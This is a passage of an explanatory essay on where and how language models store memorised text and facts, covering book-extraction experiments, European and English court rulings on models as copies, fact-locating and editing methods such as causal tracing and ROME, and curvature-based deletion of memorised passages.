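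In the other control, they tested a different model, Phi 4, on the same book, Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, and they could extract text from only four small areas of this one. Those areas contained famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which were very probably in Phi 4's training data from other sources. With long prompts, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced most of the book. Phi 4 is much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, which makes the comparison uneven, but Llama 3.1 8B is smaller still and had memorised parts of the book.

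The controls are strong evidence that the memorised text is in the weights rather than in the prompt. The prompt does affect how much text is recovered, since the coverage of *Beloved* was only about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prompts. But it works like the cue for an engram, bringing back something already stored, because without the training even a prompt sixteen times as long brought back nothing.

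### A novel from six tokens

Extracting short passages from a model doesn't prove that a whole book can be extracted, so Cooper and colleagues tried it with *Harry Potter*. They prompted Llama 3.1 70B with the six tokens "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and gives the same output every time. The model generated 50 tokens at a time with at most the last 3,000 as context, so after the first few pages its context contained only its own output. It produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting.

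The researchers tried a handful of settings first, and when the model stopped at the end of a chapter, they inserted the next chapter's heading. This help supplied little of the novel. Six tokens from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 carry at most 102 bits. If the book is about 100,000 tokens long, a model that hadn't been trained on it and gave each token a probability of 0.2 would need about 230,000 bits to encode it. Nearly all of that information must have come from the weights.

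At the estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 250 billion bits, roughly a million times as much as the novel needs.

Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested. Still, it shows that "statistics" and "copies" aren't mutually exclusive. AI companies say that the weights contain only statistical correlations, which in a sense is true even of *Harry Potter*, because the model only computes probabilities. But if it gives almost every next word of one particular novel a probability close to 1, those probabilities are statistics about that novel, and anyone can recover the text from them.

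The answer therefore depends on the book and the model. Cooper and colleagues think that Llama 3.1 70B may legally be a derivative work of *Harry Potter*, though the American fair use doctrine may permit it. They also think that memorisation is a poor basis for class actions, since the model contains almost none of *Sandman Slim*.

### What the Munich court held

*Persistence of memorization*, on the legal blog TechnoLlama, explains why this question has become important in court. If training on protected works is lawful, the owners' next best argument is that the trained model is itself an infringing copy.

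GEMA, the German collecting society for music, has won twice with this argument at the Regional Court of Munich I. The first case, against OpenAI, concerned song lyrics by nine German authors, and the court ruled on 11 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*. The court held that memorising the lyrics in the weights was reproduction under EU law, which covers copies "by any means and in any form". Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* explains that the lyrics only had to be identifiable in the model with sufficient precision and objectivity. The court accepted that an EU exception for text and data mining allows copying for analysis, but held that it doesn't cover memorisation. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's appeal is pending.

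The ruling relies on a definition of memory close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's, in which a text is in the model if someone can get it back in recognisable form. Under this definition, nobody had to locate the lyrics in the weights. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, asks whether a "probabilistic, non-perceptible encoding" should count as reproduction. The encoding's imperceptibility is a weak objection, because a compact disc also stores a song in a form people can't perceive directly. Its probabilistic nature is a bigger problem, because a court that relies on extraction has to decide how often the model must produce the text, and after how much prompting.

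In July 2026 the same chamber applied its reasoning to Suno, whose model generates music. The judgment concerned six compositions. Conventus Law reports that it prohibited four acts, including "reproduction through memorisation in the model". The court also applied American law to the training and rejected Suno's fair use defence. Suno could still appeal.

According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court reasoned that the model copies the songs because people can get the originals out of it, and compared it to a JPEG image or an MP3 file. Both formats discard some detail to save space. An MP3 file is a list of numbers that looks nothing like a song, but it counts as a copy because a player can turn it into nearly the same sound. The comparison is therefore a good answer to the objections that a model contains only numbers and that its output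 has small errors. But a model differs from an MP3 file in other ways. An MP3 encoder applies the same rules to every song, while Llama 3.1 70B kept nearly all of one novel and almost nothing of another. Someone can also delete one MP3 file without affecting the rest, but the weights that reproduce a song may also be used for other things.

### Getty and the stored image

Earlier in November 2025, the English High Court reached a different conclusion in a case that the photo agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, which makes the image model Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the model's weights were the product of statistical patterns learned in training and not an infringing copy, as MediaLaws reports. Mondaq notes that she looked at the data as the model stores it and concluded that the weights don't store or reproduce the works themselves.

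This presupposes a narrower definition of memory, in which a work is in the model only if the weights contain it before anyone runs the model. That definition resembles the view that a memory is a part of the network, but it seems to require something more like a file. The Munich court's definition suits networks better, because an encoding that nobody can read without running the model is still an encoding, and the controls on books show that it can hold a particular text.

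The two courts, however, were answering slightly different questions. The High Court had to decide whether learning from infringing copies makes a model an infringing copy itself. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, which criticises the first Munich ruling, likewise separates the trained model from the ordinary copies that developers make on their disks when they prepare the data. The High Court was right on this point. For example, Llama 3.1 70B trained on *Sandman Slim* but can reproduce almost none of it. Whether Stable Diffusion has memorised particular photographs is a separate question, which requires testing the model on those photographs.

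Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

### The Advocate General on a text in the prompt

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the question for all member states, but it may well avoid doing so in its first case on generative AI. In that case, the Hungarian publisher Like Company accuses Google of using its news articles both to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the court his advice on 3 November 2026. It isn't binding, but the judges often follow such advice (Cornelißen 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*).

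The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats "the trained model in itself" separately from the copying that happens before and during training. Both topics come under a heading which states that using protected works for training involves acts of reproduction. But Szpunar considers all the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing indicates that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he advises the court to declare them inadmissible. He also warns that some of his views on these questions are provisional. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports his view that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works.

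Szpunar thinks the case should be decided on the part of the opinion about articles that Gemini retrieves from the web while answering a question. The text of these articles is in the prompt, though Google's software puts it there and not the user. Zhang and colleagues would call this external memory that becomes contextual, so the court can rule on it without deciding what the weights contain. In his view, Google may infringe a publisher's rights if Gemini gets around a paywall or a block on bots, or if its answer follows an article so closely that readers no longer need the original.

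Like Company's own example probably fails that test. The company had published an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to Rijo, Gemini's summary included a special 25-metre pool and critics' fears for the dolphins, neither of which was in the article. Even when software retrieves a text for a model, some of what the model writes about it may come from elsewhere.

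## Whether a fact has a place in the network

The Munich court could rule that song lyrics were in OpenAI's weights without knowing which weights held them. People who want to correct or delete something a model has learned would like to know more exactly where it is stored. Many of them have looked for where a network stores a simple fact, such as the capital of France.

Asking where a network stores a fact, such as that the capital of France is Paris, can mean at least three things: where the fact can be read from the activations, where to change the network so that it answers "Berlin", or which parts the network uses to produce the answer "Paris". In an ordinary database, all three are the same place, because every query about France reads one record, and changing that record changes every answer. The first experiments on language models seemed to show something similar.

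### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing. To trace the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a researcher runs the model three times on the prompt "The capital of France is".

In the clean run, the model predicts "Paris" and the researcher saves all its activations. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vector for "France" before the first layer, so the model loses track of the country and the probability of "Paris" falls. The third run starts with the same noise, but at one position and one layer the researcher puts back the vector from the clean run and lets the model continue from there. If "Paris" recovers, that vector carried the missing information. The indirect effect of a vector $h$ is

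$$\mathrm{IE}(h)=P_{*,\,\text{clean }h}[\text{Paris}]-P_*[\text{Paris}],$$

where $P_*$ is the probability in the corrupted run.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers helped, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. But restoring a vector at the last token of the subject ("France" in the example) also helped, recovering 8.7 points at layer 15. Most of this effect came from the MLP layers. Restoring their outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

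Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve properties of France while the model processes the word "France", and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Rewriting the capital of France

To test this account, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a fact by altering one table of weights, $W$, in one MLP layer. $W$ turns the activations of the layer's neurons into the layer's output. ROME treats the whole pattern of activations as a single key $k$ and the output as a value $v=Wk$, whereas in the key-value picture of Geva and colleagues each neuron has its own key.

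Suppose someone wants the model to answer "Berlin". They first run short texts that end in "France", with 50 different random openings, and average the neurons' activations at that word to get the key $k_*$. They then search for an output $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Berlin" when asked for the capital, while changing as little as possible what it predicts after "France is a". Finally, they change the weights so that the key produces the new value:

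$$\hat W = W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia, and including it minimises the disturbance to other keys. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have the same length, the edit does not affect a country whose key is perpendicular to the key for France, and a country whose key has a cosine of 0.1 with it receives a tenth of the change.

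On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the model edited with ROME gave the desired answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did almost as well on the original wording, at 99.6 per cent, but gave the new answer to only 47.2 per cent of paraphrases. Meng and colleagues also tested the methods on false statements that a model would not have met in training. Only ROME both carried the change over to new wordings and left facts about other subjects unchanged. They took this as support for their account of where the model stores facts.

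However, no step of ROME searches for the old fact. The procedure finds an output that makes the model predict "Berlin" and installs it. In the toy MLP layer described earlier, Paris scored 5 and Rome scored 1. Adding 10 to the score for Berlin would change the answer without changing the neuron for Paris.

### Edits that work in the wrong layer

If tracing shows which layers store a fact, editing should work best in those layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts completed correctly by GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well a ROME edit to that layer replaced the right answer with a false one.

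Both measures use a scale from 0 to 1. The tracing score is the share of the lost probability that restoring activations recovers. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle, and noise reduces this to 0.001. If restoring some activations raised it to 0.462, the score would be 0.5. The editing score is the increase in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase.

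At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two scores was −0.13, so edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing scores raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and a later version of it edit, but edits to these facts also worked.

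Tracing predicted editing success poorly partly because success varied little between layers. The average editing score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. This also makes successful editing poor evidence of where a fact is stored. If a researcher can install "Berlin" at layer 5, layer 13 or layer 21, success at layer 5 doesn't show that "Paris" was there.

Hase and colleagues also tried an editing task that more closely resembles tracing, which they call Fact Forcing. The subject is noisy, and the edit has to make the model produce the *true* answer. On this task, tracing did help to predict whether an edit would succeed, although the choice of layer still mattered far more. Tracing therefore seems to measure where the model's activations carry information about the subject, but it doesn't identify which weights to change.

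### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues (2022) looked for facts on a much smaller scale and argued that two to five "knowledge neurons" hold a fact such as the capital of Canada. They scored each neuron by raising its activation gradually from zero to its normal value $\bar w$ and adding up the effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

$$\alpha=\bar w\int_0^1 P'(\gamma\bar w)\,d\gamma=P(\bar w)-P(0).$$

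Because the formula varies only one neuron, its score is simply the probability that the answer would lose if someone switched that neuron off.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of search on grammar. They gave BERT, a language model, sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. One neuron scored highly for both singular words, "this" and "that", and another for the plural words, "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons shifted the model's probabilities, as it does with facts. The method therefore assigns a rule of grammar to a few neurons, just as it does the capital of Canada, though most people would call grammar a skill.

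The small number of neurons is also partly a result of the search method. In the version that Niu and colleagues describe, a neuron qualifies if it reaches 20 per cent of the highest score on at least 70 per cent of the prompts. The researchers then raise or lower the 70 per cent threshold until between two and five neurons remain, so they would find a handful of neurons for almost anything.

Niu and colleagues also found that changing these neurons' activations had only a limited effect on which answer the model ranked first. ROME edits changed the answer more reliably but failed two further tests. One tested whether an edit held in reverse, so that a model edited to make Rome the capital of Canada would also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". The other tested whether it held for synonyms, so that changing what a dentist does about toothache would also change what a dentist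 does about tooth pain. Yao and colleagues had earlier found that edits carried over to simple rewordings about 90 per cent of the time, but to the consequences of the edited fact only about 50 per cent of the time. For example, after an edit that changed the engineer Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, a model should say that he studied in Boston instead of Dublin.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. They are right that the edits changed much less than a person means by changing a belief. But a crude edit doesn't show that the original fact was only a pattern of words. The network may also store "France, so Paris" and "Paris, so France" separately. Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to infer "B is A". If the two directions are separate, an edit to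 one will leave the other unchanged, and both could still be knowledge.

### An unexplained lookup

In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind tried to find out how the weights turn a name into a fact. They gave Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football.

The outline was fairly clear. Attention in the first two layers combines "Michael" and "Jordan" at the second word, which is necessary because many other people are called Michael or Jordan. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combination into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport. Attention heads in later layers copy the sport to the end of the prompt, even when the question is about something else. Switching off most of the other early components had little effect.

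They could not explain what happens inside those five MLP layers. They found no neuron for each athlete and no single layer that performed the lookup. One hypothesis was that the first few layers scramble each name into a distinctive code, and later layers look up the sport for that code. If this were strictly true, a probe should do no better than chance until the lookup begins, but its accuracy improved gradually from layer to layer. After more than six months of full-time work, the team more or less gave up. They recommended that other researchers treat the lookup as a black box and study its output.

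Their explanation for the failure also applies to capitals. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett played baseball, so the network needs something like a large table. An algorithm has intermediate steps that a researcher can look for, such as the carried 1 in a sum, but an arbitrary table has none. Training only has to find weights that give the right outputs, and many disorganized sets of weights do. The experiment also used far fewer facts than the roughly 10,000 neurons in each of the five layers, which left room for many different explanations.

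So a fact can be easy to read at a specific place, such as the position of "Jordan" after layer 6, even though nobody can identify which weights put it there.

### One fact in six formats

All these experiments ask about a fact in one or two similar ways. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked whether a model uses the same stored fact when the type of question changes. They used 230 facts, 46 from each of five relations: the capitals of countries, their official languages, the countries of landmarks, the headquarters of companies and the instruments of musicians. They tested each fact in six formats:

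| Format | Example for France |
|---|---|
| Completion | Continue "The capital city of France is" |
| Fill in the blank | Supply the missing word in a sentence |
| Open question | "What is the capital of France?" |
| Multiple choice | Pick Paris from four cities |
| Negative multiple choice | Pick the city that is *not* the capital |
| Verification | Judge whether Paris is the capital |

Each format had ten wordings. The researchers gave these questions to 105 saved copies of OLMo-3-7B from different points in its training, and repeated the experiment with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3.1. They counted a fact as present in a format once the probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing and averaged over the wordings, passed 0.6. The model counted as competent in a format once at least a quarter of the facts were present in that format.

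If all formats draw on one store, a model that knows the capital of France in one format should also know it in any other format in which it is competent. Let $E(f,t)$ be the first checkpoint at which fact $f$ is present in format $t$, $E(f,\bar t)$ the first at which it is present in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ the first at which the model is competent in format $t$. The prediction is

$$E(f,t)\le\max\big(E(f,\bar t),\,E(\cdot,t)\big).$$

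Suppose the model can complete the sentence about France at checkpoint 20 and becomes competent at multiple choice at checkpoint 35. It should then pass the multiple-choice question about France by checkpoint 35. If it doesn't pass until checkpoint 60, the prediction is wrong.

For the smaller model, the prediction could fail on 1,031 combinations of fact and format, and it failed on 47.9 per cent of them. For the larger model, it failed on 50.3 per cent. Changing the 0.6 threshold to 0.4 or 0.8 made little difference for the smaller model, but raising it to 0.8 reduced the prediction's failure rate for the larger model to 33.5 per cent.

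These failures don't necessarily mean that the model has separate stores. Suppose each fact has a single trace that grows stronger during training, and that answering a multiple-choice question requires a strength of 2 while answering an open question requires 5. When the trace for the capital of France is at 3, the model will pick Paris from a list but fail the open question. If a quarter of the other facts have already passed 5, this counts as a failed prediction, even though the model has only one trace of each fact.

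Some of the results fit this explanation quite well. When a fact was already present in a format where the model has to produce the answer, it appeared on time in another format in 40 to 90 per cent of cases, excluding verification. When the fact was present in a format where the model only has to choose an answer, it did so in 3 to 42 per cent of cases. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer requires less knowledge than producing one.

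They also tested statistically whether the log-probability of a right answer is the sum of one term for the fact and one for the format, and found that it isn't. In the final version of the smaller model, 23 per cent of the variation came from particular combinations of fact and format. This is harder to reconcile with a single trace. A single trace could still produce it, because a probability already close to 1 can't rise much further, which hides differences between facts.

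### Removing a fact from one format

The better evidence comes from inside the networks. Elhelo and colleagues looked for parts of the network used for only one fact in one format, this time in OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They dropped the completion format and added two-step questions, such as what the capital is of the country where a certain landmark stands.

For each combination of fact and format, they trained a mask, which is a list that marks every MLP neuron and attention head as selected or not. Training adjusts the mask to make the following total as small as possible:

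$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{nec}}+\mathcal L_{\text{suff}}+\mathcal L_{\text{spec}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{spar}}.$$

The necessity term is small if switching off the selected parts reduces the probability of the right answer to chance level. For an open question about France, the probability of "Paris" should fall to zero, and for a choice among four cities it should fall to a quarter. To test sufficiency, the researchers replace "France" in the prompt with "xx" and insert the selected parts' activations from the original prompt. The sufficiency term is small if the model answers "Paris" again. The specificity term penalises a mask if either intervention affects the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format. The last term keeps the number of selected parts low.

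The researchers tested the masks on wordings they had not used in training. In their representative example, the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the parts for one fact in one format reduced accuracy on that combination by 29 to 89 per cent of its original level, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8 per cent. Inserting the selected activations into the damaged prompt restored 69 to 102 per cent of the lost accuracy. The effect was less consistent in the largest model, where the drops ranged from 10 to 93 per cent.

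These numbers rule out the simplest comparison with a database, in which a model has one record for France and general machinery for each type of question. In such a system, damaging the record would affect questions about France in every format, and damaging the machinery for multiple choice would affect multiple-choice questions about every country. No part would matter only for multiple-choice questions about France.

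But the search rewards separation, so it can't show how much of the network's knowledge is separate. Suppose answering any question about the capital of France takes 100 shared parts and another 10 for each format. Removing the shared parts would damage answers in every format, which the specificity term forbids, so the search would return only the 10 parts specific to a format. Li and Li's search for skill heads had the same limitation. In the terms Budding takes from Davies, there may still be a common factor behind all the answers about the capital of France, along with factors that help with only some of them.

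Elhelo and colleagues found that facts were easier to remove cleanly from formats in which the model produces an answer than from formats in which it chooses one. They scored each mask on the share of the target accuracy that survived and the damage to other facts and formats, with zero for a perfectly clean removal. Scores averaged 0.11 for formats in which the model produces an answer and 0.21 for those in which it chooses one.

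They also repeated the ablations while letting the models reason in writing before they answered. For the countries of landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, removing a format's own parts reduced accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent for direct answers, but by only 12 to 30 per cent with reasoning. Removing the most damaging parts for another format reduced accuracy by at most 8 per cent for direct answers, but by 11 to 31 per cent with reasoning. A model that reasons in writing can state the fact in a different form before it answers, and it then seems to depend on the parts that serve that form.

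Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models organise facts "at least in part" by format, and their evidence supports no stronger claim. They tested only well-known facts that fit the pattern of subject, relation and object, and the masks cover only facts that a model already handled well in every format. They don't know how many sets of parts support a given combination, since a further search might find more. They also say restoring an answer doesn't mean the selected parts "fully" encode the fact, because other parts may contribute in ways the masks miss.

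Psychologists have known since the 1970s that, similarly, whether people can recall something depends on how well the test matches the way they learned it. Someone may fail to name a city but recognise it at once in a list, and few would say the person has two memories of the city.

### Spread out but readable

Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, reported in November 2026 that even when many parts of a model contribute to one fact, the individual parts usually make sense to a person. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

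Shone and Dunlap's main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. It helps the model produce "John" in answer to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel and about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention the name. The neuron's role is clearer from its contribution to the answer, which is the same both times, than from what the two prompts have in common. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Tigges and colleagues similarly found, in a different model, that most neurons have either a single role or one that matters far more than the rest.

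The John neuron helps the model recall both facts, but it is hardly where the model stores either. Switching it off might impair recall of both, along with anything else that involves the name. For France, the equivalent would be a group of neurons that boost French things, capital cities or the word "Paris", and their combined effects would produce the answer.

Shone and Dunlap were trying to explain something different from the DeepMind team, which is why they can interpret neurons in a process that the team could not explain. Someone can see that a neuron adds "John" without knowing how the weights in earlier layers came to activate it for this program and not for another. "Related to the fact" is also a loose standard, since many concepts have something to do with France.

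### Reading, changing and using

A fact can be read, changed and used at different layers even in a very simple network. Suppose that when a model processes "France", layer 5 adds 4 to the score for Paris and layer 9 adds another 4, while Rome has a score of 1 throughout. A probe can read "Paris" anywhere from layer 5 onwards. If a researcher switches off layer 5 or layer 9 alone, Paris still wins by 4 to 1, so neither layer seems necessary. If the researcher switches off both, the model answers "Rome". The researcher can also make the model answer "Berlin" by adding 10 to Berlin's score at layer 7, which contributes nothing to the original answer. The question of where to find the capital therefore has different correct answers depending on whether it means where the fact can be read (from layer 5 onwards), which layers produce the answer (5 and 9 together) or where the answer can be changed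 (layer 7 is enough).

Whether it matters where a model stores a fact depends on the purpose. If a country moves its capital, a developer updating the model needs a place where an edit works, and it matters little whether the old fact was stored there. The developer also needs to test the edit in several formats, because a model that gives the new capital when asked an open question may still pick the old one from a list.

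Someone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge has a harder job. Adding −10 to the score for Paris at layer 12 of the toy network would stop it from answering "Paris", but layers 5 and 9 would still supply the fact, and undoing the change would bring the answer back. Something like this may happen in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Hiding and removing knowledge can both lead to a low score on a test of it. To show that a fact has gone, a developer would have to look for every set of parts that the model could use to produce it, including those it uses only in other formats or when it reasons in writing.

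The claim "The model stores the capital of France in layer 15" therefore fails the test of independence as worded, because its truth depends on what the speaker means by "stores". Specifying whether "stores" refers to reading, changing or using the fact removes most of the ambiguity, though a claim about use must also specify the type of question. This ambiguity doesn't cast doubt on the fact being in the weights, whether or not it has its own place there.

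## Whether recall and reasoning use different weights

Even if a single fact, such as the capital of France, has no place of its own in a network, facts as a group could depend on different weights than reasoning does. Someone could then remove much of what a model remembers without making it reason any worse. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, October 2025) reports an experiment that came fairly close to this. The team ranked parts of the weights by how much the model's predictions depend on them across many texts, then deleted the lowest-ranked parts without searching for particular memories.

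### Sharp for one text, flat on average

The ranking uses the curvature of the loss. Suppose someone shifts a trained model's weights by a small distance $\delta$ in some direction, where a direction is a fixed recipe for changing many weights at once. Near a point where training has settled, the loss rises by about

$$\Delta L\approx\tfrac12\,c\,\delta^2,$$

where $c$ is the curvature in that direction. If $c$ is large, a tiny shift does a lot of damage. If $c$ is zero, the direction is flat and the shift makes no difference.

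Earlier researchers had found that the loss on a single memorised text is sharply curved, because exact recitation depends on precise weights. But averaging the loss over many texts flattens the directions in weight space that matter for only one of them. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a memorised speech and zero for 9,999 other texts, while a direction that helps with grammar has a curvature of 1 for all 10,000. Their average curvatures are 0.01 and 1. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected memorised text to depend mostly on directions that are flat on average.

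Nobody can compute the exact curvature of a large model. For a table of 4,000 by 10,000 weights, it would take one number for every pair of weights, or 1.6 quadrillion numbers. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller tables for each table of weights $W$:

$$F_W\approx G\otimes A,\qquad A=\mathbb E[aa^{T}],\qquad G=\mathbb E[gg^{T}].$$

Here $a$ is the input vector to $W$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of $W$. The approximation treats $a$ and $g$ as independent. The averages were taken over about 20 million tokens of the kind of text the model was trained on.

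$A$ yields a set of perpendicular input directions $v_j$ with strengths $\mu_j$, and $G$ yields output directions $u_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$. The weights are then exactly a sum of components, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{T},\qquad \text{curvature of component }(i,j)\approx\lambda_i\mu_j.$$

A component ranks high if the layer often receives strong inputs along $v_j$ and the loss is sensitive to outputs along $u_i$.

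### Deleting the flat directions

The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature, which together account for 60 per cent of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the $\lambda$s are 4 and 1 and the $\mu$s are 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first accounts for 12 of the total of 20, or 60 per cent, so the edit sets the other three to zero.

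Merullo and colleagues applied the curvature edit to two of the three weight tables in the MLPs of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that takes a list of passages to forget and learns which individual weights to switch off. The table gives percentages of correct answers, or of passages recited exactly. "Share kept" compares the curvature edit with the original model.

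| Test | Original | Curvature edit | Share kept | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training passages, next 48 tokens | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% | 6.0 |
| Historical quotations, last 8 tokens | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% | 60.0 |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% | 61.0 |
| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% | 77.9 |
| TriviaQA, facts from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% | 76.6 |
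| TriviaQA with the source supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% | 70.8 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% | 75.6 |

Across the tests they grouped together, logical reasoning kept 95 to 106 per cent of its original score, open-book questions 93 to 99 per cent, closed-book questions 74 to 86 per cent and arithmetic 66 to 74 per cent. Some individual scores fell further, such as accuracy on a test of multi-step arithmetic, which dropped from 29.2 to 11.6 per cent.

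In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but added it up to 220 instead of 260.

The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the probability it gave to the correct token fell by about 17 per cent on average.

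### A continuum, not two compartments

Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* describes a spectrum with recitation at one end, logical reasoning at the other, and facts and arithmetic in between. Some reports instead described the result as a clean split. Gülen (2025), in *New research shows AI logic survives even when its memory is erased*, wrote of "a clear separation of these functions". Chiasmic (2025), in *Researchers isolate memorization from problem-solving in AI neural networks*, linked to an Ars Technica report whose web address places memories and logic "in different neural regions".

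The word "regions" is misleading because the directions the edit keeps and the directions it deletes involve the same weights. Suppose a model has only two weights, 5 and 3. They are the sum of a shared part, (4, 4), and a contrasting part, (1, −1). Deleting the contrasting part changes both weights to 4 but removes neither weight.

Facts also vary in where they lie on the spectrum. Accuracy barely changed for common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 per cent of its original level for the chief executives of companies. The edited model still completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and recited the opening of the United States Constitution, but it no longer produced Shakespeare's next line after "Double, double toil and trouble".

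This pattern makes sense if curvature mainly measures how widely the model uses a direction across the sampled text. A memory used in many texts can then rank higher than a skill used in few. Merullo and colleagues accept that some flat directions may contain precise, sophisticated mechanisms rather than memorised items. The damage to arithmetic therefore doesn't show whether a model remembers sums or computes them.

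All-or-nothing scoring may also exaggerate the gap between recitation and reasoning. An accuracy of 93 per cent per token would explain the fall to 3 per cent on the 48-token passages. But it would preserve more than half of the eight-token quotations, so the fall to 16 per cent on those shows more serious damage. On the reasoning side, even guessing "true" or "false" on the Boolean expressions would keep 65 per cent of the original score.

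Merullo and colleagues' example of improved reasoning is also unconvincing. When asked to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", the edited model grouped the terms wrongly and incorrectly treated "False or not (True)" as true. It then reached the correct answer, "False", by luck. The original model made similar mistakes and got the wrong answer.

The order of tasks may also depend on the method. BalancedSubnet suppressed nearly all the passages on its list and left closed-book facts almost untouched, so a model can stop reciting particular texts without losing many facts. However, the edited model often produced nonsense such as "measure measure measure" in place of the listed passages, and it could still recite most of the unlisted quotations. A simpler edit, which deleted the weakest components of the weights in layer 21 without measuring curvature, reduced recitation to 3.0 and 17.5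 per cent on the two sets. Measuring curvature is therefore evidently not the only good way to find weights that recitation needs.

### Later tests of the curvature method

Merullo and colleagues also tried their edit on an image classifier trained on data with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. Before the edit, the classifier reproduced 81.6 per cent of the wrong labels, which it had memorised. After the edit, it reproduced 3.5 per cent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent.

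In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on small networks, where they could calculate each layer's curvature without K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs and 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorising. When they kept only about 45 of the sharpest directions in the first layer, the classifier retained nearly all its accuracy on photographs, but its accuracy on the noise images fell below 30 per cent. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions.

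When they trained another classifier with some wrong labels, the result depended on which images they used to measure curvature. The separation was clear with correctly labelled images, but for the network as a whole it broke down when they included the wrongly labelled ones. If language models behave similarly, measuring curvature on text full of sums might move arithmetic towards the sharp end of the spectrum.

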